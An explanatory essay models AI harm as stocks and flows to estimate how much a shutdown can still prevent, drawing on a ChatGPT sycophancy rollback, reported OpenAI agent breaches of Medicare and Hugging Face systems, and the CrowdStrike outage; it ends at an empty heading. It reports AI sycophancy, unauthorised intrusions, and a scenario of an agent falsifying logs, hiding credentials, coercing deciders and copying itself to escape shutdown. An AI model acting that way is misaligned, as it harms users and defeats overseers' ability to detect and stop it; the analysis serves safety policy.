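# Stock and flow of harm as a model of what an AI shutdown can still prevent

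## Stocks, flows and what a shutdown changes

A shutdown, or "stop", ends the operation of an AI system. The company behind the system may withdraw it, a court may forbid it, a cloud provider may cut off its computing power, or an engineer may switch it off. If the system has been doing harm, a stop prevents only the harm it would have gone on to do, not what people have already suffered. The amount prevented depends mostly on how late the stop comes and how long the system would otherwise have stayed in use.

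A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount per unit of time. Suppose a government agency uses an automated checker of benefit claims that wrongly penalises 1,000 people a month. That rate is the flow of harm. The stock of harm is the number of wrongly penalised people whose penalties nobody has yet put right. If nobody puts any of them right, the stock reaches 12,000 people after a year. If the agency then switches the checker off, the flow drops to zero immediately, but the stock stays at 12,000.

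Units are the quickest way to tell a stock from a flow. Here the stock is measured in people and the flow in people per month, so their sizes can't be compared, any more than a distance can be compared with a speed. Dividing the stock by the flow gives a time, so 12,000 people at 1,000 a month is twelve months of harm.

Stocks and flows are usually pictured as a bathtub, where the water is the stock, the tap supplies the inflow and the drain takes the outflow. The level rises only while inflow exceeds outflow, and falls only while the reverse is true. Closing the tap stops the rise, but the tub empties only through the drain. For harm, the drain is whatever heals people or makes good their losses, such as refunds and corrected records, and some harms have no drain at all. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a classification of the responses that followed AI incidents, places discontinuing a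 product among structural changes meant to prevent future harm, which in this model means reducing the inflow.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, give the rule as an integral, which adds up the difference between inflow and outflow over time:

S(t) = S(t₀) + ∫ (inflow − outflow) dt, from t₀ to t

Here S is the stock and t₀ is the starting time. If the stock starts at zero, harm flows in at a constant rate h, and nothing drains out, the integral simplifies to S = h × t. For the benefits checker, this is 1,000 × 12. A shutdown sets h to zero but does not remove the harm already accumulated in S.

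### Where the distinction comes from

Bookkeepers have worked with stocks and flows for centuries. A balance sheet shows what a firm owns and owes on one date, and an income statement shows what it earned and spent over a period. The economist Irving Fisher defined the terms for economics in 1896, using capital as his main example of a stock. Economists kept confusing the two, and in the 1930s Michał Kalecki mocked economics as the science of confusing stocks with flows. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, later based a modelling method, system dynamics, on stocks and flows. It represents a firm, a city or a climate as a set of stocks, the flows that fill and drain them, and the feedback loops that link them.

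The closest analogue to the shutdown problem is in the economics of pollution. *Accumulating Pollutants* (Phaneuf and Requate, 2023), a chapter of an environmental economics textbook, contrasts noise with carbon dioxide. Noise does its damage as a flow, so the damage ends when the noise stops. Carbon dioxide accumulates and does its damage as a stock. Lead also accumulates, and stays in the soil long after cars stop burning leaded petrol. Some pollutants do both kinds of damage. An explainer from the London School of Economics uses the greenhouse effect to show why stock pollutants are awkward to manage. The effect depends on the stock of gas in the air, while people control the rate at which they add to it. Whoever can shut down an AI system is in much the same position, since they can stop it from adding to the harm but can't remove the harm that has already accumulated by switching it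 off.

Some AI harms are like noise pollution, which ends when its source is removed. If a fleet of driverless cars blocks a street, towing the cars away clears it. The harm from the benefits checker is more like lead pollution, since each penalty stays on the claimant's record and leaves them with less money even after the software has gone. *Algorithmic pollution*, a 2021 article in the *Journal of Information Technology*, classed the harmful effects of automated decisions in welfare, health care, education and policing as a new type of pollution in the literal sense.

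The parallel is loose in one respect, because climate economists track a stock of gas that then causes damage, while S is a stock of the damage itself. A tonne of carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for as long as it stays in the air, whereas a wrong penalty may or may not lead to further losses, such as rent arrears and then an eviction. The basic model leaves out these further losses.

### The timeline and its symbols

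Six events mark the life of a harmful system. Some of them can coincide.

| Event | In the benefits checker | Time since first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The agency puts the checker into service | Zero or earlier |
| First harm | The checker penalises someone wrongly | Zero |
| Discovery | Somebody establishes that the penalties are wrong | Detection lag |
| Decision | Somebody with the authority orders the checker off | Between discovery and stop |
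| Effective stop | The checker issues its last penalty | L, the stop lag |
| Planned retirement | The agency would have replaced the checker anyway | T, the deployment lifetime (60 months) |

The clock starts at the first harm because a system can run for months without hurting anyone, until an update or a new group of users changes that. The stop lag L includes the detection lag and the time people take to decide and to carry out the decision. The deployment lifetime T matters because every system eventually goes out of use. A stop does not count as preventing penalties that the checker would never have issued.

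C stands for the harm that stopping the system does to people who rely on it. For example, if the agency has no other way to process claims, switching off the checker delays correct payments as well as wrong penalties.

The record of real stops is a reason to distinguish the decision to stop an AI system from the effective stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) began with 1,400 AI incidents, set aside 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, and counted 241 stops in the remaining 1,213. Companies and other private institutions withdrew the system in 76 cases, agencies or executives ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34. Only 32 were real-time technical stops, the "kill switch" in the strict sense. The other 209, or 87%, went through an institution. These counts don't measure how long the stops took, but an institution has to learn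 of the problem, decide on a response and have someone carry it out, and the flow of harm continues in the meantime.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about extreme risk. It argues that the simple case for the off switch assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, that the activity sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. The first assumption is a condition on L, the second concerns whether h falls to zero, and the third is a condition on C. The paper adds that where other people and systems have already acted on an AI system's outputs, switching off the original may help without stopping the wider process or reversing its consequences. It makes this point qualitatively and does not estimate how much harm would remain.

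### Why people misjudge accumulation

Closing a tap does not empty a tub. Experiments suggest that this is less obvious than it seems, so a model may be useful.

In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed students at MIT's business school a picture of a bathtub with a graph of the water running in and out, and asked them to draw the amount of water in the tub over time. In the easier version, the tub starts with 100 litres, gains 25 litres a second for four seconds, loses 25 litres a second for the next four, and so on. The right answer is a zigzag between 100 and 200 litres. Cronin and colleagues later reported that fewer than half the students answered correctly.

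To learn why, Cronin and colleagues gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store in each minute of half an hour. The students could read the graph, as 96% found the minute when the most people entered and 95% found the minute when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute takes no arithmetic, because the store fills for as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the two lines cross. Yet 29% picked the minute when the store was filling fastest.

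Confusing presentation and low motivation do not explain the errors well. Results did not improve significantly with a simpler graph showing 12 minutes of data, a table or a written list. Rewriting the problem to be about a bathtub did not help either, although only 13 people received that version, too few to show much. In another test, 32 undergraduates could leave an hour-long session as soon as they had answered everything correctly. On the first try, 16% found the fullest minute and 13% the emptiest. After six attempts, with the experimenter marking each wrong answer, nearly a fifth still had not found the fullest minute.

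In the easiest task, 37 undergraduates were asked how many people would be in a store at the end of each minute if it started empty and, for five minutes, ten people entered and five left every minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net number of people entering each minute (the flow) rather than the number inside (the stock).

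Cronin and colleagues call the underlying habit the correlation heuristic. People assume that a stock has the same shape over time as the flow that feeds it. When 282 graduate students drew the number of people in a store from graphs of the flows, 54% drew a correct curve, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow exactly. Someone who reasons this way will expect the stock of harm to drop when the flow drops to zero. That would explain why people so easily conclude that the harm is over once the system is off.

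The explanation is plausible, but the experiment closest to a shutdown supports it only in part. In *Cloudy skies* (2002), Sterman and Booth Sweeney asked students to imagine that all human emissions of carbon dioxide stopped permanently in 2000, and to draw the amount in the atmosphere up to 2050. The correct curve peaks at once and then declines slowly, because plants and oceans go on absorbing the gas. In the climate model they used, fifty years without emissions only brought the amount back to its 1990 level. Only 22% of the 97 MIT students and 36% of the 44 business students at the University of Chicago drew such a curve.

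Most of these people misjudged what follows a complete stop. The most common mistake at MIT, made by 31% of the students, was to draw a stock of carbon dioxide that levels off and never falls. Another 8% drew it rising forever, and only 4% drew the sudden drop that "off means over" would predict. The students' temperature curves fit the correlation heuristic better, since the most common error there was an immediate peak and fall. But the carbon dioxide answers are safer evidence, because Sterman and Booth Sweeney judged the temperature curves against a 1997 model and describe the temperature response as highly uncertain.

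None of these experiments dealt with AI or harm to people. They show that educated adults are bad at working out a stock from its flows, but not that the public believes a shutdown undoes past harm. The flat line that was wrong for carbon dioxide would be right for a harm that nobody repairs.

### Stocks and flows in earlier work on AI

Several writers have applied system dynamics to AI, mostly to study questions other than shutdowns. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) draws on the system dynamics literature to criticise regulation that sorts AI systems into fixed risk classes. It argues that harm is often delayed and that feedback loops can amplify it or shift it elsewhere, so a rule aimed at one harm may produce another. Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* simulates the effect of AI investment on jobs and inequality in the United States. In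 that simulation, the spread of the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models could push American unemployment to 6.5% without intervention.

The model closest in subject is a 2026 model of what it would take to pause AI development, from a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In its three layers, technology and markets drive AI forward, people perceive present and future harms, and politics responds. In the central loop, more capable AI causes more harm, harm causes public grievance, grievance leads to regulation, and regulation slows progress. Quantities range from 0 to 1, and a smooth "incident rate" replaces separate headline events. In the model, harm is a source of political pressure, and the model does not represent how much harm a pause would prevent or leave behind.

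The stock-and-flow model of a shutdown therefore combines ideas from several fields and is not an established theory with its own name. The bookkeeping comes from accounting and system dynamics, the contrast between harm that lingers and harm that ends comes from pollution economics, and the timeline follows findings from legal and incident research on how systems actually stop.

The stock-and-flow model is also open to an old complaint about system dynamics, that putting a precise number on something poorly understood makes it look settled. The defence offered for the pause model is that having to be specific exposed assumptions its builders had not known they were making. That is a fair reply, but the complaint still applies to harm. A count of "12,000 people wrongly penalised" gives the same weight to someone who lost a week's shopping money and someone who lost a home. Measuring money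 lost or months of hardship instead could give a different stock from the same events, so anyone who applies the model to a real system has to choose the unit first and defend the choice.

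## Stop lag and deployment lifetime

A system that harms h people a month for T months harms h × T people in all. If a stop takes effect after L months, it comes too late for h × L of them and spares the remaining h × (T − L). Dividing the number spared by the total gives the preventable share:

preventable share = h(T − L) / hT = 1 − L/T

Over its 60 months the benefits checker would wrongly penalise 60,000 people. Stopping it at month 3 would spare 57,000 of them (95%), and stopping it at month 48 would spare 12,000 (20%). Each month of delay means another 1,000 people are wrongly penalised, until month 60, when the agency would have retired the checker anyway. The share of harm a stop prevents is therefore zero whenever the stop lag L equals or exceeds the deployment lifetime T. These figures assume a constant flow of harm, which is a simplification.

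The flow cancels out of the formula, so a checker that wrongly penalised ten people a month would have the same preventable share at month 3 as one that wrongly penalised a million. In practice, though, the flow affects L, because people notice large harms sooner. Suppose nobody sees a pattern in the complaints until 3,000 people have received wrong penalties. At 1,000 a month that happens at month 3, when 95% of the harm is still preventable. At 100 a month it happens at month 30, when half is. At 50 a month it happens at month 60, when the agency retires the checker and there is no harm left to prevent. A slower harm does less damage in total, but a stop is also less likely to come in time to prevent much of it.

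### Where the time goes

The stop lag has four parts. Discovery is the detection lag, and disclosure is the time it takes for news of the harm to reach people who can act on it. Decision lasts until one of them orders a stop, and execution lasts until the order takes effect. Each month of lag harms 1,000 more people, whichever part it falls in, so an agency that wants a shorter lag should start with the part that is easiest to shorten.

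All four parts were short when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

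The stop lag was therefore about five days. Discovery took roughly three days and execution took one. Disclosure took no time because the company that found the problem also controlled the system.

OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. If it had trusted the testers, most users would never have used the sycophantic version. The time it takes to discover a problem therefore depends partly on how much evidence an organisation demands before it accepts that the problem exists.

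Disclosure can take weeks when one organisation finds the harm and another has to deal with it. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days after that. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.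 The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing, twelve days after its email. Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents put it in June, as does OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which the company apologised. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the company admitted it should have notified the government sooner.

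The breach was a single episode, and OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of continuing access. A faster warning would therefore have let the agency fix the hole sooner, but it would not have cut off a flow of harm from that agent. Discovery and disclosure took 83 days, even though OpenAI had a large security team and full records of what its agents did. If the supplier of the benefits checker had taken as long from first harm to email, about 2,700 people would have received wrong penalties before the email arrived. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to disclose the incident, but not the 54 days before it had documented the incident.

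### Deciding to stop

Once the right people know about a harm, stopping it may be easy. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who thinks a local cutoff is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." The delay comes from the people who have to decide to do it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, told Hall that somebody has to judge when a shutdown is warranted, perhaps before all the information is in. Vermeer added that companies have little incentive to use any kill switch they have, since a shutdown would lose them money and help their competitors. The benefits agency is in a similar position, because stopping the checker makes trouble for the agency, while the delay harms claimants.

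Some of the delay is logistical. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what an official must find out before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. If the official starts looking for these answers only after discovery, the time spent searching adds to L.

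Much of that work can happen beforehand. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advises developers to settle in advance what would trigger a restriction and who may order it, and to agree with customers on a fallback in case the service goes down. Time spent on this before the first harm does not count towards L. The paper also describes milder measures than a shutdown, such as capping the number of requests a model will answer in an hour. A manager can order a cap on weaker evidence than a shutdown would need, because a mistaken cap does less damage. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on the Sunday night similarly reduced the flow of harm before the full rollback.

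Nitzberg suggested reversing the default, so that each chip in a data centre would stop working unless it received a fresh message from the authorities every minute. Execution would then take about a minute, but somebody would still have to discover the harm and decide to withhold the message.

### When the operator can't or won't stop the system

Execution is likely to be slowest when the people running a system are unable or unwilling to switch it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut off the electricity in that case.

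The white paper treats a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly. The first five are monitoring, cutting the system's network access and revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, and forcing network companies to disconnect the site. Each can fail for its own reason. An AI agent may hide what it is doing or hold passwords that nobody knows about. Copies may be running on machines that the developer doesn't control. The data centre's operator may refuse to act or be impossible to reach, and a court order takes time. Disconnecting the site means reaching many private companies, and missing one leaves the site connected. If the authorities try these steps in turn, the time they spend on each failed step adds to the stop lag.

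Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It supplies the firm with false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing wrong. The licence gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent.

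A capable agent could lengthen its own stop lag. It could delay discovery by falsifying records, and delay the decision to stop it by persuading or coercing whoever has to make it. The benefits checker does nothing to avoid discovery, so its stop lag depends only on the people around it. Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to make all the earlier safeguards fail together, so such a failure might not be bad luck.

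Cutting the grid connection might not work even if an official could order it. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. The US government already relies on this backup power. In July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The law is also an obstacle. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity rules do not provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial facility, or for a computing site that endangers people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but the process might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

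These findings cover only US law and a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a graver emergency, as Colgan and colleagues note, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Most stops also don't involve cutting the power. In *The Law of Stop*, withdrawals by companies and other private institutions were the most common kind of stop, and a willing company can act about as fast as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Still, the white paper identifies a gap in current policy proposals, which deal with who should decide to stop a system but barely cover how to carry out the decision.

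### Process safety time

How short a stop lag must be depends on the harm, since five days is excellent for some harms and five minutes is too long for others. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants set this limit using the process safety time, the interval between a fault and the accident it will cause if nothing intervenes. They require detection and response together to fit inside that interval, with a margin.

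Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails and the vessel will burst ten minutes later. If a sensor takes one minute to register the rising temperature and a valve takes two minutes to close, the system is safe with seven minutes to spare. But if an operator must also confirm the alarm, and operators typically take 15 minutes, the vessel bursts first. A faster valve would not help, because confirmation alone takes longer than ten minutes. Preventing the burst requires removing the confirmation step or slowing the reaction.

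This rule and the preventable share suit different kinds of harm. A shutdown prevents all of an accident if it comes before the deadline and none of it otherwise. The time allowed is also counted from an earlier point, the fault, before anyone has been harmed. A steady flow of harm such as the checker's has no such deadline, and a stop that comes a month late fails to prevent a sixtieth of the total.

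If the agency announces penalties before it takes the money, though, it has a short deadline for cancelling each one. With four weeks' notice, switching the checker off and cancelling all pending penalties spares about 900 more people than only switching it off. This takes little effort, but someone has to remember the penalties already in the queue.

The deadline for shutting down an AI agent that can copy itself is the moment it starts running somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues argue, in almost the same terms as the engineers, that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent facing shutdown can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Engineers can calculate from physics how long a reactor takes to overheat, but the time an agent needs to find new hardware is harder to estimate because it depends on the agent's abilities and the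 security of other people's computers, both of which change.

Some companies have begun to set time limits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, CyberScoop reported that the company had promised to alert staff within 30 minutes if its systems detected a problem, and to pause the work automatically if the problem went unresolved. The automatic pause may well matter more than the alert. According to the tabled documents, the Medicare breach happened at around four to five in the morning, so anyone hoping to interrupt it probably had an hour or less. An alert that took 30 minutes would have used up much of that time before anyone read it. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that automated systems can fail rapidly.

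### Which lifetime counts

T, the other half of the formula, is how long the harm would have continued if nobody had intervened. It may not match the end date in a contract, because an AI system is usually a series of model versions inside a product, which serves some practice, such as checking benefit claims, that may outlive the product. Each has its own lifetime, so T depends on where the fault lies.

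A version of a model can be short-lived. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. If the sycophantic version would otherwise have stayed in use for ten weeks, stopping it after five days prevented roughly 93% of the harm it would have done. If a fault in such a version took 83 days to discover, as long as the Australian government took to hear about the Medicare breach, OpenAI would already have replaced the version. L would then exceed T, and a stop would prevent none of the version's harm.

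That conclusion holds only if the next version is free of the fault. Suppose the benefits agency installs a new version of its checker every six months, and somebody discovers the wrong penalties at month 8. The original version was replaced two months earlier, but if both versions learned from the same faulty income records, the replacement makes the same mistakes and the flow of harm has not paused. The relevant lifetime is then the product's 60 months rather than the original version's six, and a stop at month 8 can still prevent 87% of the harm, or 52,000 wrong penalties. If the agency planned to buy another checker after that and train it on the same records, the lifetime is even longer.

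To prevent all the remaining harm, a stop has to cover every version that has the fault. If the agency withdraws only the version in service at month 8, and its successor arrives on schedule at month 12 with the same fault, the withdrawal spares 4,000 people. To spare all 52,000, the agency has to correct the records or give up automated checking. If T is the product's lifetime but the stop covers only one version, the model wrongly counts continuing harm as prevented.

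The ChatGPT case falls between a faulty version and a faulty practice. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes in one update, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which suggests that the version was at fault. But the company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. A milder sycophancy may therefore come from the practice of training models to please their users. Restoring the previous version removed what the April update had added, and the 93% figure applies only to that addition.

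### Whether the past matters at all

The decision whether to switch the checker off at month 48 depends on whether sparing 12,000 people is worth the stopping cost C. Knowing that only 20% of the harm is still preventable is of little use, because the other 48,000 people have their penalties whatever happens next. If the agency could instead stop a checker with a planned life of 15 months at month 3, the preventable share would be 80%, but a stop would again spare 12,000 people. If the stopping costs are equal, the case for stopping is equally strong for both checkers.

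The objection is correct. A low preventable share is never a reason to leave a harmful system running, but the share is useful for judging the arrangements that led up to the stop. If an agency stops its checker at month 48, most of the harm has already happened, and faster discovery or disclosure could have prevented up to four times as much as the stop did. A decision-maker who looks only at the remaining 12,000 would miss this.

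Elapsed time can also affect the decision indirectly, as evidence about how much life the system has left. So far the checker has had a fixed retirement date. Many systems have none, and run until a budget cut, a new minister or a better product ends them. Suppose that all anyone knows is the average lifetime, M, and that the chance of retirement is the same in every month. The probability that the system is still running after t months is then e^(−t/M), where e is about 2.718. Weighting the flow of harm by that probability and adding it up over all future time gives the expected total:

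∫ h e^(−t/M) dt, from 0 to ∞ = hM

Summing from L instead of zero gives the expected harm that a stop at L can prevent, hM × e^(−L/M). Dividing by the total gives the preventable share, e^(−L/M).

With an average lifetime of 60 months, a stop planned for month 48 has L/M = 0.8 and an expected share of 45%, compared with 20% for a lifetime fixed at 60 months. If 100 agencies each had such a checker, about 55 would have retired theirs by month 48, and a stop would prevent nothing at those agencies. Because the chance of retirement does not rise with age, the other 45 checkers would each run for another 60 months on average and penalise another 60,000 people. Stopping them would therefore prevent 2.7 million penalties out of an expected 6 million across all 100 agencies, or 45%.

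| Stop at month | Share, lifetime fixed at 60 months | Share, uncertain lifetime averaging 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 95% |
| 12 | 80% | 82% |
| 30 | 50% | 61% |
| 48 | 20% | 45% |
| 60 | 0% | 37% |
| 90 | 0% | 22% |

The two columns are nearly equal for an early stop but diverge for a late one. Whatever the pattern of retirements, an uncertain lifetime never gives the lower figure, because the expected harm before the stop cannot exceed h × L, and it is less if some systems retire before then. So for a constant flow, 1 − L/M is the minimum share of harm that a stop can prevent, and using an average lifetime in the simple formula will understate what a late stop can prevent.

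The realistic pattern depends on the system. A checker bought on a five-year contract with no option to renew has a nearly fixed lifetime. A model that its maker replaces whenever a better one is ready is closer to having a constant chance of retirement. An old system that many other services rely on may be less likely to be retired next month than a new one, in which case its age suggests that it will stay in use for a long time.

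The difference can decide whether a stop is worthwhile. Suppose switching off the checker at month 48 would delay payments, doing as much harm as 20,000 wrong penalties. If the agency is certain to retire the checker twelve months later, the stop prevents only 12,000 wrong penalties and so does more harm than it prevents. If retirement is as uncertain at month 48 as it was at launch, the stop prevents an expected 60,000 wrong penalties, three times the harm it does.

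## Harm that grows, fades or comes all at once

The formula 1 − L/T treats every month of a system's life as equally harmful, and few systems behave like that. A system that gains users harms more people each month, and one that has already reached most of the people it can harm does less. A faulty update can do nearly all of its damage within an hour. If h(t) stands for the flow of harm at time t, the harm still to come after a stop is the area under the curve of h(t) between L and T. Dividing that by the whole area gives the general formula:

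preventable share = [∫ h(t) dt, from L to T] / [∫ h(t) dt, from 0 to T]

When h is constant it cancels, and (T − L)/T remains.

### Growing and fading flows

Suppose the agency keeps extending its benefits checker to new districts, so that the flow of wrong penalties doubles every year. The harm in each of the five years is then in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 16, which adds up to 31. A stop after four years prevents the fifth year's harm, which is 16/31 of the total, or 52%. Integrating the flow h(t) = h₀ × 2^t, where h₀ is the flow at the start and t is in years, gives the same share, (2⁵ − 2⁴)/(2⁵ − 2⁰).

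If the flow of harm halves every year instead, the harm over five years is in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, and a shutdown after four years prevents only 1/31 of the total, or about 3%. With a constant flow, it would prevent 20%.

These shares can be converted into numbers of people using three hypothetical checkers that would each wrongly penalise 60,000 people over 60 months. The growing one starts at about 110 people a month and ends at about 3,600, the fading one does the reverse, and the constant one stays at 1,000. Stopping each checker at month 48 spares about 31,000 people in the growing case, 12,000 in the constant case and 1,900 in the fading case.

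| Stop after | Flow doubles yearly | Constant flow | Flow halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99% | 95% | 84% |
| 1 year | 97% | 80% | 48% |
| 2 years | 90% | 60% | 23% |
| 3 years | 77% | 40% | 10% |
| 4 years | 52% | 20% | 3% |

The same lag gives such different answers because the preventable share depends on how much of the harm has already happened, and L/T measures only how much of the time has passed. After four years, a fifth of the time remains in all three cases. But half the harm is still to come from the checker whose harm grows, while the one whose harm fades did half of its harm within the first year.

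The harm from delaying a shutdown differs in the same way, because the system keeps harming people during the delay. Waiting from month 3 to month 4 means about 140 more people are harmed if the flow is growing and 2,900 if it is fading. Waiting from month 48 to month 49 means 1,800 more are harmed if it is growing and 220 if it is fading.

An agency learns of a fading harm earliest but has the least time to decide what to do about it. Suppose again that nobody sees a pattern until 3,000 people have received wrong penalties. An immediate stop would then prevent 95% of the harm in all three cases, because 57,000 of the 60,000 penalties are still to come. But the pattern appears after 16 months with the growing checker, after three months with the constant one and in less than a month with the fading one. If the agency then deliberates for six months, another 2,000 people receive wrong penalties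 in the growing case, 6,000 in the constant case and 17,000 in the fading case.

### Reading the curve correctly

Harm can fade because the system has already harmed most of the people it could. Suppose the income records of about 62,000 claimants would confuse the checker, and each month it penalises 5.6% of those it has not yet penalised. The flow of harm halves every year because the number of people left to penalise does, and after five years the checker has penalised 97% of the 62,000. Harm can also fade because claimants learn to protect themselves, perhaps by attaching payslips to every claim. The monthly figures could be the same in both cases, although in the second most of the people at risk would have escaped penalties.

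A manager who watches only the monthly complaints might conclude in either case that the problem is going away. If the pool is running out, the complaints are falling only because fewer people are left to harm. The stock of harm rises throughout, and expecting it to fall with the flow is the mistake that the department-store experiments exposed. The 3% figure holds only if nobody new joins the pool. If new claimants with the same kind of records keep arriving, the flow levels off at their arrival rate, and a late stop prevents more harm than one would predict from the curve so far.

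When harm is growing, people can make the opposite mistake and underestimate what a stop would prevent. By month 48 the growing checker has harmed about 29,000 people, an average of 600 a month. Someone who projects that average over the final year would expect a stop to spare about 7,300 people, but it would spare 31,000.

The 52% is a forecast that assumes continued doubling, which can't go on for ever. If the checker stopped spreading after the fourth year and the flow then held steady, the preventable share would be 43%, still more than twice the constant-flow figure. For a growing harm, the current flow is therefore a better guide to the value of a stop than the average flow so far, even if the growth may not continue.

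### The CrowdStrike update

Some harm arrives so quickly that most of it has happened before anyone can respond. The best-documented recent example came not from an AI system but from Falcon, software that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike makes to watch computers for intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updated Falcon's detection rules, which are separate from its machine-learning models, ten to twelve times a day. Adam Meyers, one of the company's senior vice presidents, told a congressional hearing that each update went to all customers "in one session" (hearing transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

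CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one of the updates, released on 19 July 2024, contained rules written for 21 inputs, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the software never had to read it. The new rule required a comparison with that input, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

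CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company published the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. This stop lag was 78 minutes, compared with five days for the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed about 8.5 million machines in that time, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many belonged to organisations that run critical services, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres went down. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

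The withdrawal protected machines that were switched off or disconnected during those 78 minutes. They received the corrected file when they came online and did not crash. The timing probably increased their number, because the update went out in the early afternoon in Sydney but at six in the morning in Berlin and just after midnight in New York, when many office computers in Europe and America would have been off. The faulty file would have crashed many of those too if it had still been in circulation when people started work.

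A somewhat faster withdrawal might have made little difference for machines already online. CrowdStrike sent the file to everybody at once, so most of these machines probably received it soon after 04:09. In that case the flow of crashes peaked early and then faded as fewer connected machines were left to crash, and a stop after 39 minutes would have prevented far fewer than half of the crashes.

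Withdrawing the file did not by itself restore the machines that had crashed. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the alert it sent to customers that day, included a workaround for computers that kept crashing before they could receive the corrected version. On 22 July the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) wrote to the company's chief executive, citing reports that recovery could take days and millions of hours of manual labour. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online; the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

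Accounts differ on how much of this work people did by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, say that each computer needed direct manual access. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, says that CrowdStrike began with manual repair and introduced automated techniques on 22 July, and that most of the recovery came with automation. Both may be right about different customers. Tully and colleagues probed hospital networks from outside and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Most of the affected services recovered within six hours, days before CrowdStrike introduced the automated techniques, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. The services that failed included fetal monitoring and access to patients' scans.

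### Knight Capital

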